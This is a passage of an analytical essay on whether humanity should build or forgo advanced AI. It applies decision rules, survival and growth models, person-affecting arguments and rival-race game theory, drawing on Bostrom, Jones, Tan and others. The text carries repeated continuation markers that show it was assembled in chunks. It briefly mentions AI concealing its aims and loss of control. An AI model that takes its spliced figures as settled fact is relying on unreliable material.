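They expect a safe level because people become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. A rich society gains less from an extra dollar of consumption and places more value on the lives it could lose. In the fuller model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, and danger rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

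Danger can fall fast enough for long-run survival only if *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. At 1, danger falls too slowly, and below 1 it levels off above zero. The model also assumes that spending on safety works well enough for a society to reduce danger without becoming poorer.

With *γ* at 1.5, a current risk of 0.1 per cent a year and other illustrative values, civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. Skipping ten years ahead raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the AI risks people usually discuss, and an extra one per cent chance of an AI disaster would nearly cancel it.

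The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the argument, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model escapes this criticism because in it technology raises the danger directly, and survival depends on people paying to reduce that danger.

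A reply in the forum thread *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises another worry. If the danger is low today but would peak very high, it might be better to stop here than to go through the peak. In the example above, raising the danger in the second century from 0.3 to 3 per cent a year cuts the chance of reaching safety to about 4 per cent. Stopping would then give better odds of survival for roughly the first 3,100 years. Someone who cares only about the very long run should still prefer the 4 per cent chance, since stopping eventually leads to certain destruction, but that would be a hard case to put to voters.

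All of this concerns state hazard, and step hazard gives less support to speed. If each new technology brings a fixed chance of disaster, however quickly it follows the last one, speed doesn't change the total risk. Going faster raises the total if introducing technologies close together makes each of them more dangerous, and lowers it if this makes each of them safer. Speed is more likely to help a society that spends more on safety when it faces more danger. But if steps are the only source of danger, stopping completely is safest. That is a large concession in the case of AI, since those who want to forgo it see building it as an extremely dangerous step.

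In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes their statement that this rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk, and argues that pausing only lengthens humanity's exposure to danger.

That goes well beyond the result. A positive growth rate rules out a permanent stop but not temporary pauses, and the safest rate could still be far below the one at which AI companies are now moving. General technological growth is also not the same as progress in AI.

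### Would giving up AI halt everything else?

Forgoing advanced AI would remove one technology or family of technologies and leave the rest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their basic result applies only when every influence on danger speeds up together. In practice, they write, promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

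They also give an example in which faster technological growth is fatal. Suppose the danger in any year is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as safety tools improve, and that this factor falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the total danger is finite and civilisation might survive. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total danger is infinite and civilisation is certain to fail. An advance in AI that outpaced safety work would have this structure.

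A world without advanced AI could become safer in the same gradual way. Suppose its risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls each year by 1 per cent of its previous level, to 0.099 per cent in the second year and so on. The yearly risks then add up to about 10 per cent, and civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk falls by only a tenth of a per cent of its previous level each year, the chance is about 37 per cent. Better vaccines, arms control and narrow AI might all contribute. To show that only advanced AI can end the exposure, someone would have to explain why these measures could not keep the risk falling at a reasonable rate for a few centuries.

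MacAskill's book offers part of an explanation. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and so far the world has kept progress going by adding researchers. That will stop being possible if populations shrink, unless AI can do the research. This is a good reason to expect slower progress without AI, but a weaker reason to expect none. Even if technological capacity grew by only 0.1 per cent a year, it would double more than 140 times in 100,000 years, so permanent stagnation would require progress to stop almost entirely.

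The effect of a ban would depend on how governments enforced it. A law against training the most capable general systems could leave medical AI alone. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban the computing infrastructure that supports advanced AI, along with research into better algorithms. A ban that broad would probably hold back much other science, which would lower the value of forgoing AI.

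Advanced AI might also fail to remove the danger. Building it offers an escape from state hazard only if the world that follows is safer than the present one. A controlled AI system could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, as Bostrom hopes. But the same abilities could help someone start a war or design a weapon, and a system that seemed safe at first would have more opportunities to cause harm with every year of use. If the risk after building settled at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have accepted the danger of building advanced AI and be no safer afterwards.

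Stopping just short of advanced AI could also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that systems near that level could spread the ability to make bioweapons, run huge swarms of drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to cause a war. A society that stops there could therefore face a higher state hazard than today's, without the technology that was supposed to reduce it. Someone who expects near-advanced systems to be very dangerous has a case for stopping earlier, or for continuing past that point.

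### Can a society change its mind?

A society that gives up AI can usually reconsider, whereas extinction is irreversible. If the risk of civilisation ending is 0.1 per cent a year, it has an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years, which gives later generations plenty of time to notice that progress has stalled or that the danger is growing. This weakens the comparison between stagnation and extinction, because stagnation is a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if it is permanent. Being able to reconsider helps less against sudden disasters. An engineered plague might give no warning, and advanced AI would probably take too long to build once the plague had begun.

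Many people who want to stop AI development expect it to resume. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour eventually building superintelligence after a very long delay, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. A 50-year delay at 0.1 per cent a year would add about 5 percentage points of risk. That would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the chance of an AI disaster from 50 per cent to 20, but not if it reduced it from 5 per cent to 4.

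In Gan's model, a policy that delays each stage of AI development by up to a year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8. An AI laboratory first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it can follow that path with a smaller share and put the rest into safety. The result depends on safety research being productive enough, however, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection it provides.

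### Could a pause become permanent?

Some opponents of a pause accept that a short one might be useful but object that it could turn into a ban. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended operations at its older nuclear plants for three months. The suspension became part of a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Regulators can also effectively ban a technology by continually raising the standard for approval.

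A pause on AI development may be especially hard to end. If it ends only when developers prove their systems safe, it might never end, because nobody knows how to prove that a capable system isn't concealing its aims. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause. When it was lifted, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI might advance suddenly. A government that foresaw this jump would have a reason to extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger.

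History does not show that pauses usually become permanent. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within a couple of years, once they had agreed on safety rules. In 2017, the American government ended its 2014 pause on funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on weapons tests collapsed in 1961, and the treaty that three of them signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests. These few cases can't establish how often a pause on AI would become permanent, but they suggest that a clear and achievable condition for ending it would help prevent that.

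The argument's proponents also say that a lasting ban would require extraordinary enforcement, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich and the cost of training a given system keeps falling. They suggest that only a world government with intrusive surveillance could maintain a ban for more than a few decades. If so, most pauses would break down well before they became permanent, which is in tension with the worry about permanent stagnation. The remaining danger is that governments would create such a regime to prevent a breakdown. That would be a serious harm even if AI development later resumed, but a different one from stagnation.

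Whether a pause is better than building now depends on how likely the pause is to become permanent. Suppose building now has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and a pause would raise this to 80 per cent. With the values in the payoff table, building now has an expected value of 60. A pause is worth 80 in expectation if it ends and 40 if it becomes permanent, so pausing has the higher expected value if the chance of permanence is below 50 per cent. If a permanent pause led to collapse and was worth nothing, that chance would have to be below 25 per cent.

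These limits are high because the assumed improvement in safety is large. If a pause raised the chance of safety only from 60 to 65 per cent, the limits would fall to 20 per cent and about 8 per cent. The possibility that a pause becomes permanent is therefore a strong objection to pauses that would achieve little, but a fairly weak one to pauses that would make AI much safer.

### Collapse in the payoff table

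The exposure argument adds the same third state to the table as the plague example did, except that the collapse could have any cause. The figures in brackets are regrets.

| | AI is safe | AI is deadly | Collapse without AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 (0) | 0 (40) | 100 (0) | 40 |
| Forgo | 40 (60) | 40 (0) | 0 (100) | 100 |

The column represents both the claim that the world is doomed without AI and the claim that AI would save it. If AI could not prevent the collapse, building would also be worth 0 there, and that state would give no reason to prefer building.

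As before, the options tie under maximin. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing their next-worst results, which favours Build. If those were also equal, it would compare the next ones, and so on.

This verdict is fragile because it depends on how finely someone divides the states. The next table splits the deadly state into loss of control and deliberate misuse, and then splits the collapse into a plague and a nuclear war.

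| List of states | Build, worst result first | Forgo, worst result first | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 40, 40 | Build |
| Deadly state split in two | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 40, 40, 40 | Forgo |
| Collapse split in two as well | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 40, 40, 40 | Build |

Nothing about AI or the rest of the world changes between the rows. Leximin's verdict depends on the number of disasters listed, and that number depends on how someone describes them. One way to make the list less arbitrary is to ask two yes-or-no questions: would AI be safe, and would civilisation survive without it? That gives four states, including one in which AI is deadly and the world would have collapsed anyway. Building then has results of 0, 0, 100 and 100, and forgoing has results of 0, 0, 40 and 40, so leximin favours building. But someone who thought AI could go wrong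 in several distinct ways could reasonably divide the states further and get the opposite answer, so a tie-break this sensitive to wording shouldn't decide whether to build advanced AI.

Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, since splitting a state leaves each option's largest regret unchanged. It picks Build, whose largest regret is 40, compared with 100 for forgoing. In the original two-state table, raising the value of forgoing from 40 to 60 made this rule favour forgoing. Once collapse is included as a state, even a value of 95 is not enough, because the largest regret of forgoing is still 100. A single credible story about a catastrophe that only AI could prevent therefore has a very large effect on minimax regret, however improbable the story is.

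Under expected utility and REU, the effect depends on the probability of collapse. Let *p* again be the chance that AI is safe, and suppose safe AI would always prevent the collapse.

| Chance of collapse without AI | Expected utility builds if *p* exceeds | REU (*k* = 2) builds if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.32 |

A substantial chance of collapse without advanced AI makes building it easier to justify, but isn't enough to justify a very dangerous project. For someone who gives AI only a 1 per cent chance of being safe, building it would have the higher expected utility only if the chance of collapse without it were above 97.5 per cent.

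## Does the verdict change if only people alive today count?

Nobody knows whether civilisation would collapse without advanced AI, but everyone now alive will almost certainly die without some radical advance in medicine. Those deaths matter a great deal in Bostrom's surgery comparison because he adopts a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. People often hold this view because they think never being born harms nobody. It implies that human extinction would be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, and that the loss of later generations would not make it worse.

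Forgoing AI would end in the same eight billion deaths, spread over roughly a century. About 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom remarks that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. This casts doubt on the second premise of the maximin argument, that forgoing AI could not lead to anything as bad as building it.

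### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live 40 more years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so people could expect about 1,400 more years.

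Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Building gives people more years on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold would change little even if the figure of 1,400 years were a good deal too high. If civilisation faced a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of destruction with or without AI, the 1,400 years would fall to about 580 and the threshold only to 93 per cent. But the result depends on a cure for ageing. If success added just 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

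### The cautious rules, counted in years of life

Bostrom's figures fit the first payoff table, with years of life in place of points.

| | AI is safe | AI is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,400 | 0 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 |

Maximin still forbids building, because forgoing AI gives people 40 years and the worst outcome of building gives them none. Minimax regret strongly favours building, since the largest regret is 40 years for building and 1,360 for forgoing. It would favour forgoing only if safe AI gave people less than 80 years.

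Under REU, building is worth (1 − *x*)ᵏ × 1,400 years, so the threshold for acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 83 per cent at *k* = 2 and 69 per cent at *k* = 3. Even at *k* = 10, it is still very high, at 30 per cent.

These calculations treat the 40 years as certain, but a person who forgoes AI might live another 70 years or die in a car crash tomorrow. If dying tomorrow is a possible outcome, the worst result of either option is about zero, so maximin ranks the two equally. REU is much less sensitive to this change. If people face a constant yearly risk of death, the uncertainty divides the REU of both options by *k*, so the thresholds stay at 83 and 69 per cent.

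The tie depends on whether the worst case is for one person or for everyone. Any one person might die tomorrow, but without AI it would take something like a nuclear war to kill everyone tomorrow. A government adding up the remaining years of eight billion people can treat deaths from car crashes as part of the average. For that government, maximin still forbids building AI unless a general collapse is also among the possible outcomes without it.

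Bostrom's arithmetic treats individual and shared risks alike. He notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population killed at launch. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would then average 42 years per person, slightly better than forgoing the launch. Most people would find that monstrous. A defender of the model can reply that sacrificing most of humanity is wrong whatever the average, and that such unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. This reply seems right, but it means average years of life can't settle the question alone.

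### How much is the thousandth year worth?

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom takes this as a sign that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many, so he models the value of a life as rising more slowly than its length. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, so the value of *L* years is proportional to *L*^0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. In the simple model, this lowers the threshold only from 97 to 93 per cent.

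Curvature and REU represent different kinds of caution. Curvature changes how much each outcome is worth, while *k* changes how much weight its probability gets, so someone can have both kinds.

Impatience has a much larger effect. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, Bostrom's formula shrinks the 40 years to about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33. He also considers whether life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which would instead raise the value of launching. The next table applies expected utility and REU to these variants, assuming that people must build now or never.

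| Assumptions | Expected utility builds if risk is below | REU (*k* = 2) builds if risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years against 1,400 | 97% | 83% |
| With curvature of 0.26 | 93% | 73% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 25% |
| With 3% discounting and life twice as good | 72% | 47% |
| With all three | 61% | 38% |

The last row uses Bostrom's main setting for risk aversion. When he also allows people to wait for safety research, his models usually recommend a fairly short delay. Nobody has had to choose between lives of 40 and 1,400 years, so applying an estimate from health economics to such a choice is a considerable stretch. But the discount rate deserves more scrutiny than the curvature because it affects the verdict more.

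### Priority to the worse off

Old, ill and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, a view called prioritarianism, should therefore usually want AI sooner. In the simple model age makes little difference, because 1,400 years is far longer than anyone's remaining life expectancy. But with 3 per cent discounting, the threshold is about 87 per cent for someone who expects to live five more years and 34 per cent for someone who expects to live 60.

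Giving priority to the worst-off people is different from giving priority to the worst case. If a government cares only about its worst-off citizen, and that person will die this week unless something changes, it should build AI at any risk short of certain disaster. Forgoing AI gives the person almost nothing, while building it might give them 1,400 years. Maximin therefore favours building here if it is applied to positions in society, as Rawls applied it, although it forbids building when applied to states of the world.

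The effect of prioritarianism also depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, the old get more weight and the case for speed grows stronger. If they are those whose whole lives will be shortest, the result is similar in rich countries, where Bostrom thinks people around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespan. The result is less clear in poor countries, because many children there die very young.

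What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view strongly supports the opposite conclusion. It holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that further years add little. A 30-year-old then has 40 years that count whether or not anyone builds AI, so a longer life is no reason to accept any risk. If AI made those 40 years twice as good, the threshold for acceptable risk would be 50 per cent.

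Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that people who hold it are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which a successful launch might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about the value of living to 900.

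### Wealth is worth less risk than longer life

The acceptable risk is far lower if AI mainly makes people richer. Jones (2023) supposes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI raises the growth of consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. His model isn't strictly person-affecting, because it also counts people born later, though at a discount. It uses expected utility and represents caution through *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

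| *γ* | Acceptable risk for faster growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The middle row shows why even great wealth justifies so little risk. At *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and death is worth zero. Jones chose the 7 to match the value that Americans place on avoiding a risk of death. A year at today's standard of living is worth 6, and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, infinite wealth would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7 per cent.

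Jones finds the same pattern when people choose how long to run a dangerous AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction. At *γ* = 1 they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. At *γ* = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, even at *γ* = 1.

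Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again because they are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. In his model, the value of the future depends on a discount rate of 1 per cent plus the yearly risk of death. Halving that risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 lowers the total from 2 per cent to 1.5, which makes the future worth a third more. That justifies a 25 per cent risk of extinction even with no gain in wealth.

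Risk aversion in Buchak's sense would lower these figures further. At *γ* = 2, REU with *k* = 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 4.9 to about 2.5 per cent if AI only speeds up growth, and from 29 to about 16 per cent if it also halves the death rate.

The gap between Jones and Bostrom comes mostly from how long they assume people would live. Jones considers life expectancy doubling from 100 to 200 years, while Bostrom considers a 35-fold increase in the years people have left. With Bostrom's death rates and constant consumption, Jones's method gives an acceptable risk of about 69 per cent. Either model gives a high threshold to anyone who thinks superintelligence would cure ageing, but someone who expects it to bring mainly wealth should accept only a small risk, unless *γ* is close to 1.

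Jones's later work shows that spending on safety can be worthwhile even when the threshold is high. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much making it safer is worth, giving future generations no weight. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. The right amount to spend then depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and the average across his simulations is above 8 per cent. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the right amount is zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk is negligible or the money would do no good.

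### Other routes to longer life

Bostrom's simple model assumes that people now alive will get much longer lives only through superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false choice. They want more biomedical research, helped by narrow AI, and recommend brain preservation for people who would die before the cures arrive. They think sick and dying people probably have a better chance of survival if humanity stops frontier AI development.

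Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one of these routes would give people now alive the same 1,400 years. Forgoing AI is then worth 448 years on average, and the threshold for building falls from 97 per cent to 68 per cent. Each further 10 points of probability lowers the threshold by nearly 10 points. REU at *k* = 2 gives a threshold of 66 per cent, almost the same as expected utility, because forgoing AI is now a gamble too, so risk aversion counts against both options.

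So alternatives lower the threshold in proportion to their chance of success, and they would need a very good chance to bring it down to 10 or 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, since they think disaster is close to certain. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent gets little support from this argument unless they are also impatient or expect modest gains from AI. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from other sources would be a reason to launch later, but he expects them to arrive slowly because clinical trials and reaching most of the world take time.

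### The people left out

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and that this is very uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to establish longtermism. The effect on the threshold is easy to calculate. Let *F* be the number of years that future people would live for each person alive now. Extinction would lose all of those years. If they are otherwise the same whether people forgo AI or build it safely, building gives more years on average when

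*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

A steady population of eight billion lives one such year per person every year, so *F* is roughly the number of years civilisation would last.

| *F* | Expected utility builds if risk is below | REU (*k* = 2) builds if risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Someone who gives future people a tenth of the weight of present ones can divide *F* by ten. Even then, the threshold falls from 97 per cent to 57 if civilisation would last 10,000 years. Häggström is right that Bostrom's result depends on leaving out future generations.

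Including future people need not favour caution. The table assumes that civilisation would last just as long without AI, which people who fear stagnation or collapse dispute. Safe AI might also improve the lives of future people. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at *γ* = 2. But if that AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations live longer too. The rise to 91 per cent assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI, which is very hard to believe over many generations.

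Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's models describe what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, but people plainly care about things other than the length and quality of their own lives, including whether humanity continues. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since young and old care about each other, but this covers only people who are already alive. Häggström, like Yudkowsky and Soares, adds that nobody has asked the public to consent to the gamble.

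Bostrom's defence is that he never claimed to give a complete answer. His subtitle limits the paper to "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", he leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note posted with the paper, he adds that judging the best timing overall requires considering other important factors. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without taking responsibility for it.

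That criticism seems too harsh, because working out what one moral view implies is ordinary philosophy. Bostrom also states the restriction clearly and repeats it in his conclusions, just before he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence.

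## What if a rival builds it anyway?

Bostrom's patient can refuse the operation, but a company or government that refuses to build advanced AI can't stop others from building it, and its people would still die if that AI killed everyone. The tables so far leave this out because they treat humanity as a single decision-maker, so forgoing AI means that nobody builds it.

According to TRT World, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, and that laboratories want government-backed rules that bind every company. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American laboratories and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed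 down alone.

### The table for a single actor

Suppose a country must choose whether to build advanced AI, and a rival might build it either way. A value of 20 stands for a world that survives under the rival's lasting dominance. For now, assume that if the country builds advanced AI, it does so before its rival.

| | No rival, AI is safe | No rival, AI is deadly | Rival builds, AI is safe | Rival builds, AI is deadly | Worst result |
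|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Forgoing AI no longer guarantees 40. Its worst result is zero, the same as for building, so maximin ranks the two equally and gives the country no reason to abstain alone or to race. Minimax regret favours building because its largest regret is 40, compared with 80 for forgoing.

The maximin verdict therefore depends on who applies the rule. The next table omits the possibility of a collapse without AI, which would produce a tie for humanity too.

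| Who decides | What happens if it forgoes AI | Worst result of forgoing | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its competitors carry on | 0 | Tie |
| One state | Its own companies stop and foreign ones carry on | 0 | Tie |
| A coalition of leading states | Nobody builds unless a member cheats or an outsider catches up | 40, or 0 if either threat is credible | Forgo, or tie |
| Humanity | Nobody builds | 40 | Forgo |

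Only humanity as a whole could choose a world without advanced AI, and nobody is in a position to make that choice for it.

Under expected utility and REU, the verdict depends on how likely the rival is to build if this country doesn't.

| Chance that the rival builds | Expected utility builds if *p* exceeds | REU (*k* = 2) builds if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
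| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the last row, even someone who gives AI only a 10 per cent chance of being safe would build it under either rule, because the disaster will probably happen anyway. This result assumes that AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it and however many countries compete, which is probably false.

### Losing to a rival and dying with one

People who worry about falling behind may fear that a rival might lose control of its AI and kill everyone, or that it might keep control and dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats defeat, loss of control and war as separate dangers of racing. It quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that Cold War "Better dead than Red" reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall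 behind.

Maximin leads to the opposite conclusion if life under a rival is better than extinction. Suppose the rival is certain to build safe AI. The worst outcome of abstaining is then the rival's dominance, worth 20, while racing could end in extinction, worth zero. Under maximin, the country should let the rival win. If the rival's AI might be deadly too, both options could end in extinction and the tie returns. Racing would then improve the worst case only if the country could guarantee both that it would win and that its own AI would be safe. Maximin is little help even to someone who thinks the rival's rule would be worse than extinction, because a country that races can still lose.

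A country can use the rules that include probabilities to weigh losing the race against disaster. Suppose the rival is certain to build the AI, which has a 60 per cent chance of being safe if the country stays out of the race. Joining gives the country an even chance of winning but leaves both sides less time for safety.

| Value of life under the rival | Expected utility races if the chance of safety stays above | REU (*k* = 2) races if it stays above |
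|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 42% |
| 60 | 45% | 56% |

If defeat is nearly as bad as extinction, expected utility favors competing unless doing so cuts the chance of safety by more than two-thirds. If defeat is bearable, either rule favors competing only when the cut is modest.

A race could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues think it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and would make the balance of power harder to judge. For now they find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking the other over what looks like harmless research, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

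Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make the race safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't strike first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. If both assumptions held, racing could improve the odds, but it wouldn't improve the worst case.

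### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the severity of a possible disaster won't make rivals hold back, because the disaster would hit both of them whoever caused it.

In Tan's model, AI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise each side suffers a loss of *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

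first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Moving first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.5, *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *V* is 10. A player expects −46 from deploying and −50 from letting the rival deploy, so it deploys. If it counts its own share of the possible disaster, it should want *V* to be above 102 before anyone deploys. A planner who cared about both players would want *V* to be above 202.

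Tan leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, which would be worth zero to both players, because the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy if the player waits. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

Racing looks protective to a player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If a player puts its own chance at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, the premium is 10 in this example, enough to make it deploy even if AI were worth nothing to it. Both players may believe that their own AI would be safer, although at most one of them can be right.

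One remedy Tan considers is sharing the prize, because neither side would have a reason to hurry if the loser received half of *V*. Another is requiring each side to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed uncertified AI. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the problem entirely, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much when *D* is the cost of global ruin.

### Can self-interest favour a moratorium?

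A different game gives a more hopeful answer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and observing a moratorium. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winning state raced and zero if it observed the moratorium.

A safe win is worth 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything, so a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*. Losing control is worth −*C*. Both states maximise expected utility. If they are evenly matched, a state does better to observe the moratorium when its rival does so too if

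*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ) / 0.30 − 1,

and it does better to observe the moratorium even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(*e*ᴮ − 1) / 0.30 − 1.

Here *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. It equals 0.15 divided by *σ*, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Stop if the rival stops | Stop even if the rival races |
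|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Both states race when *C* is below both thresholds and stop when it is above both. When *C* is between the thresholds, each state will stop only if it expects the other to stop, which the paper calls Trust. A large lead can produce another situation, called Subversion. If the leader would win 95 per cent of the time on equal terms, it stops at any positive *C*, but the laggard keeps racing unless *C* is above about 3.9.

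On the scale used here, a safe win is worth 100 and extinction zero. In the top row, two evenly matched states could sustain a moratorium only if each valued life under the rival at 61 or more. A state would stop while its rival raced only if it valued life under that rival at about 90 or more. If both states put the value at 20, both would race. So fear of losing control isn't enough to sustain a moratorium unless states also find defeat tolerable. Promises to share the benefits of AI, or to leave the loser's government alone, would help make defeat tolerable.

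A more dangerous race makes trust more important. If the risk from racing were 50 per cent instead of 15, a joint moratorium would be worthwhile at any positive *C* in the top row, but a state would stop alone only if *C* were above about 73. This result is partly an artefact of the model's assumption that taking more risk increases speed.

A state that observes the "moratorium" in this game can still win the race, because it is still developing AI, only slowly and with perfect safety. Neither state can choose a world without superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public see losing control as increasingly harmful. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such answers may reflect how likely people think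 disaster is as much as how bad they think it would be, and these two beliefs have different effects in the game.

### What can a leading country do alone?

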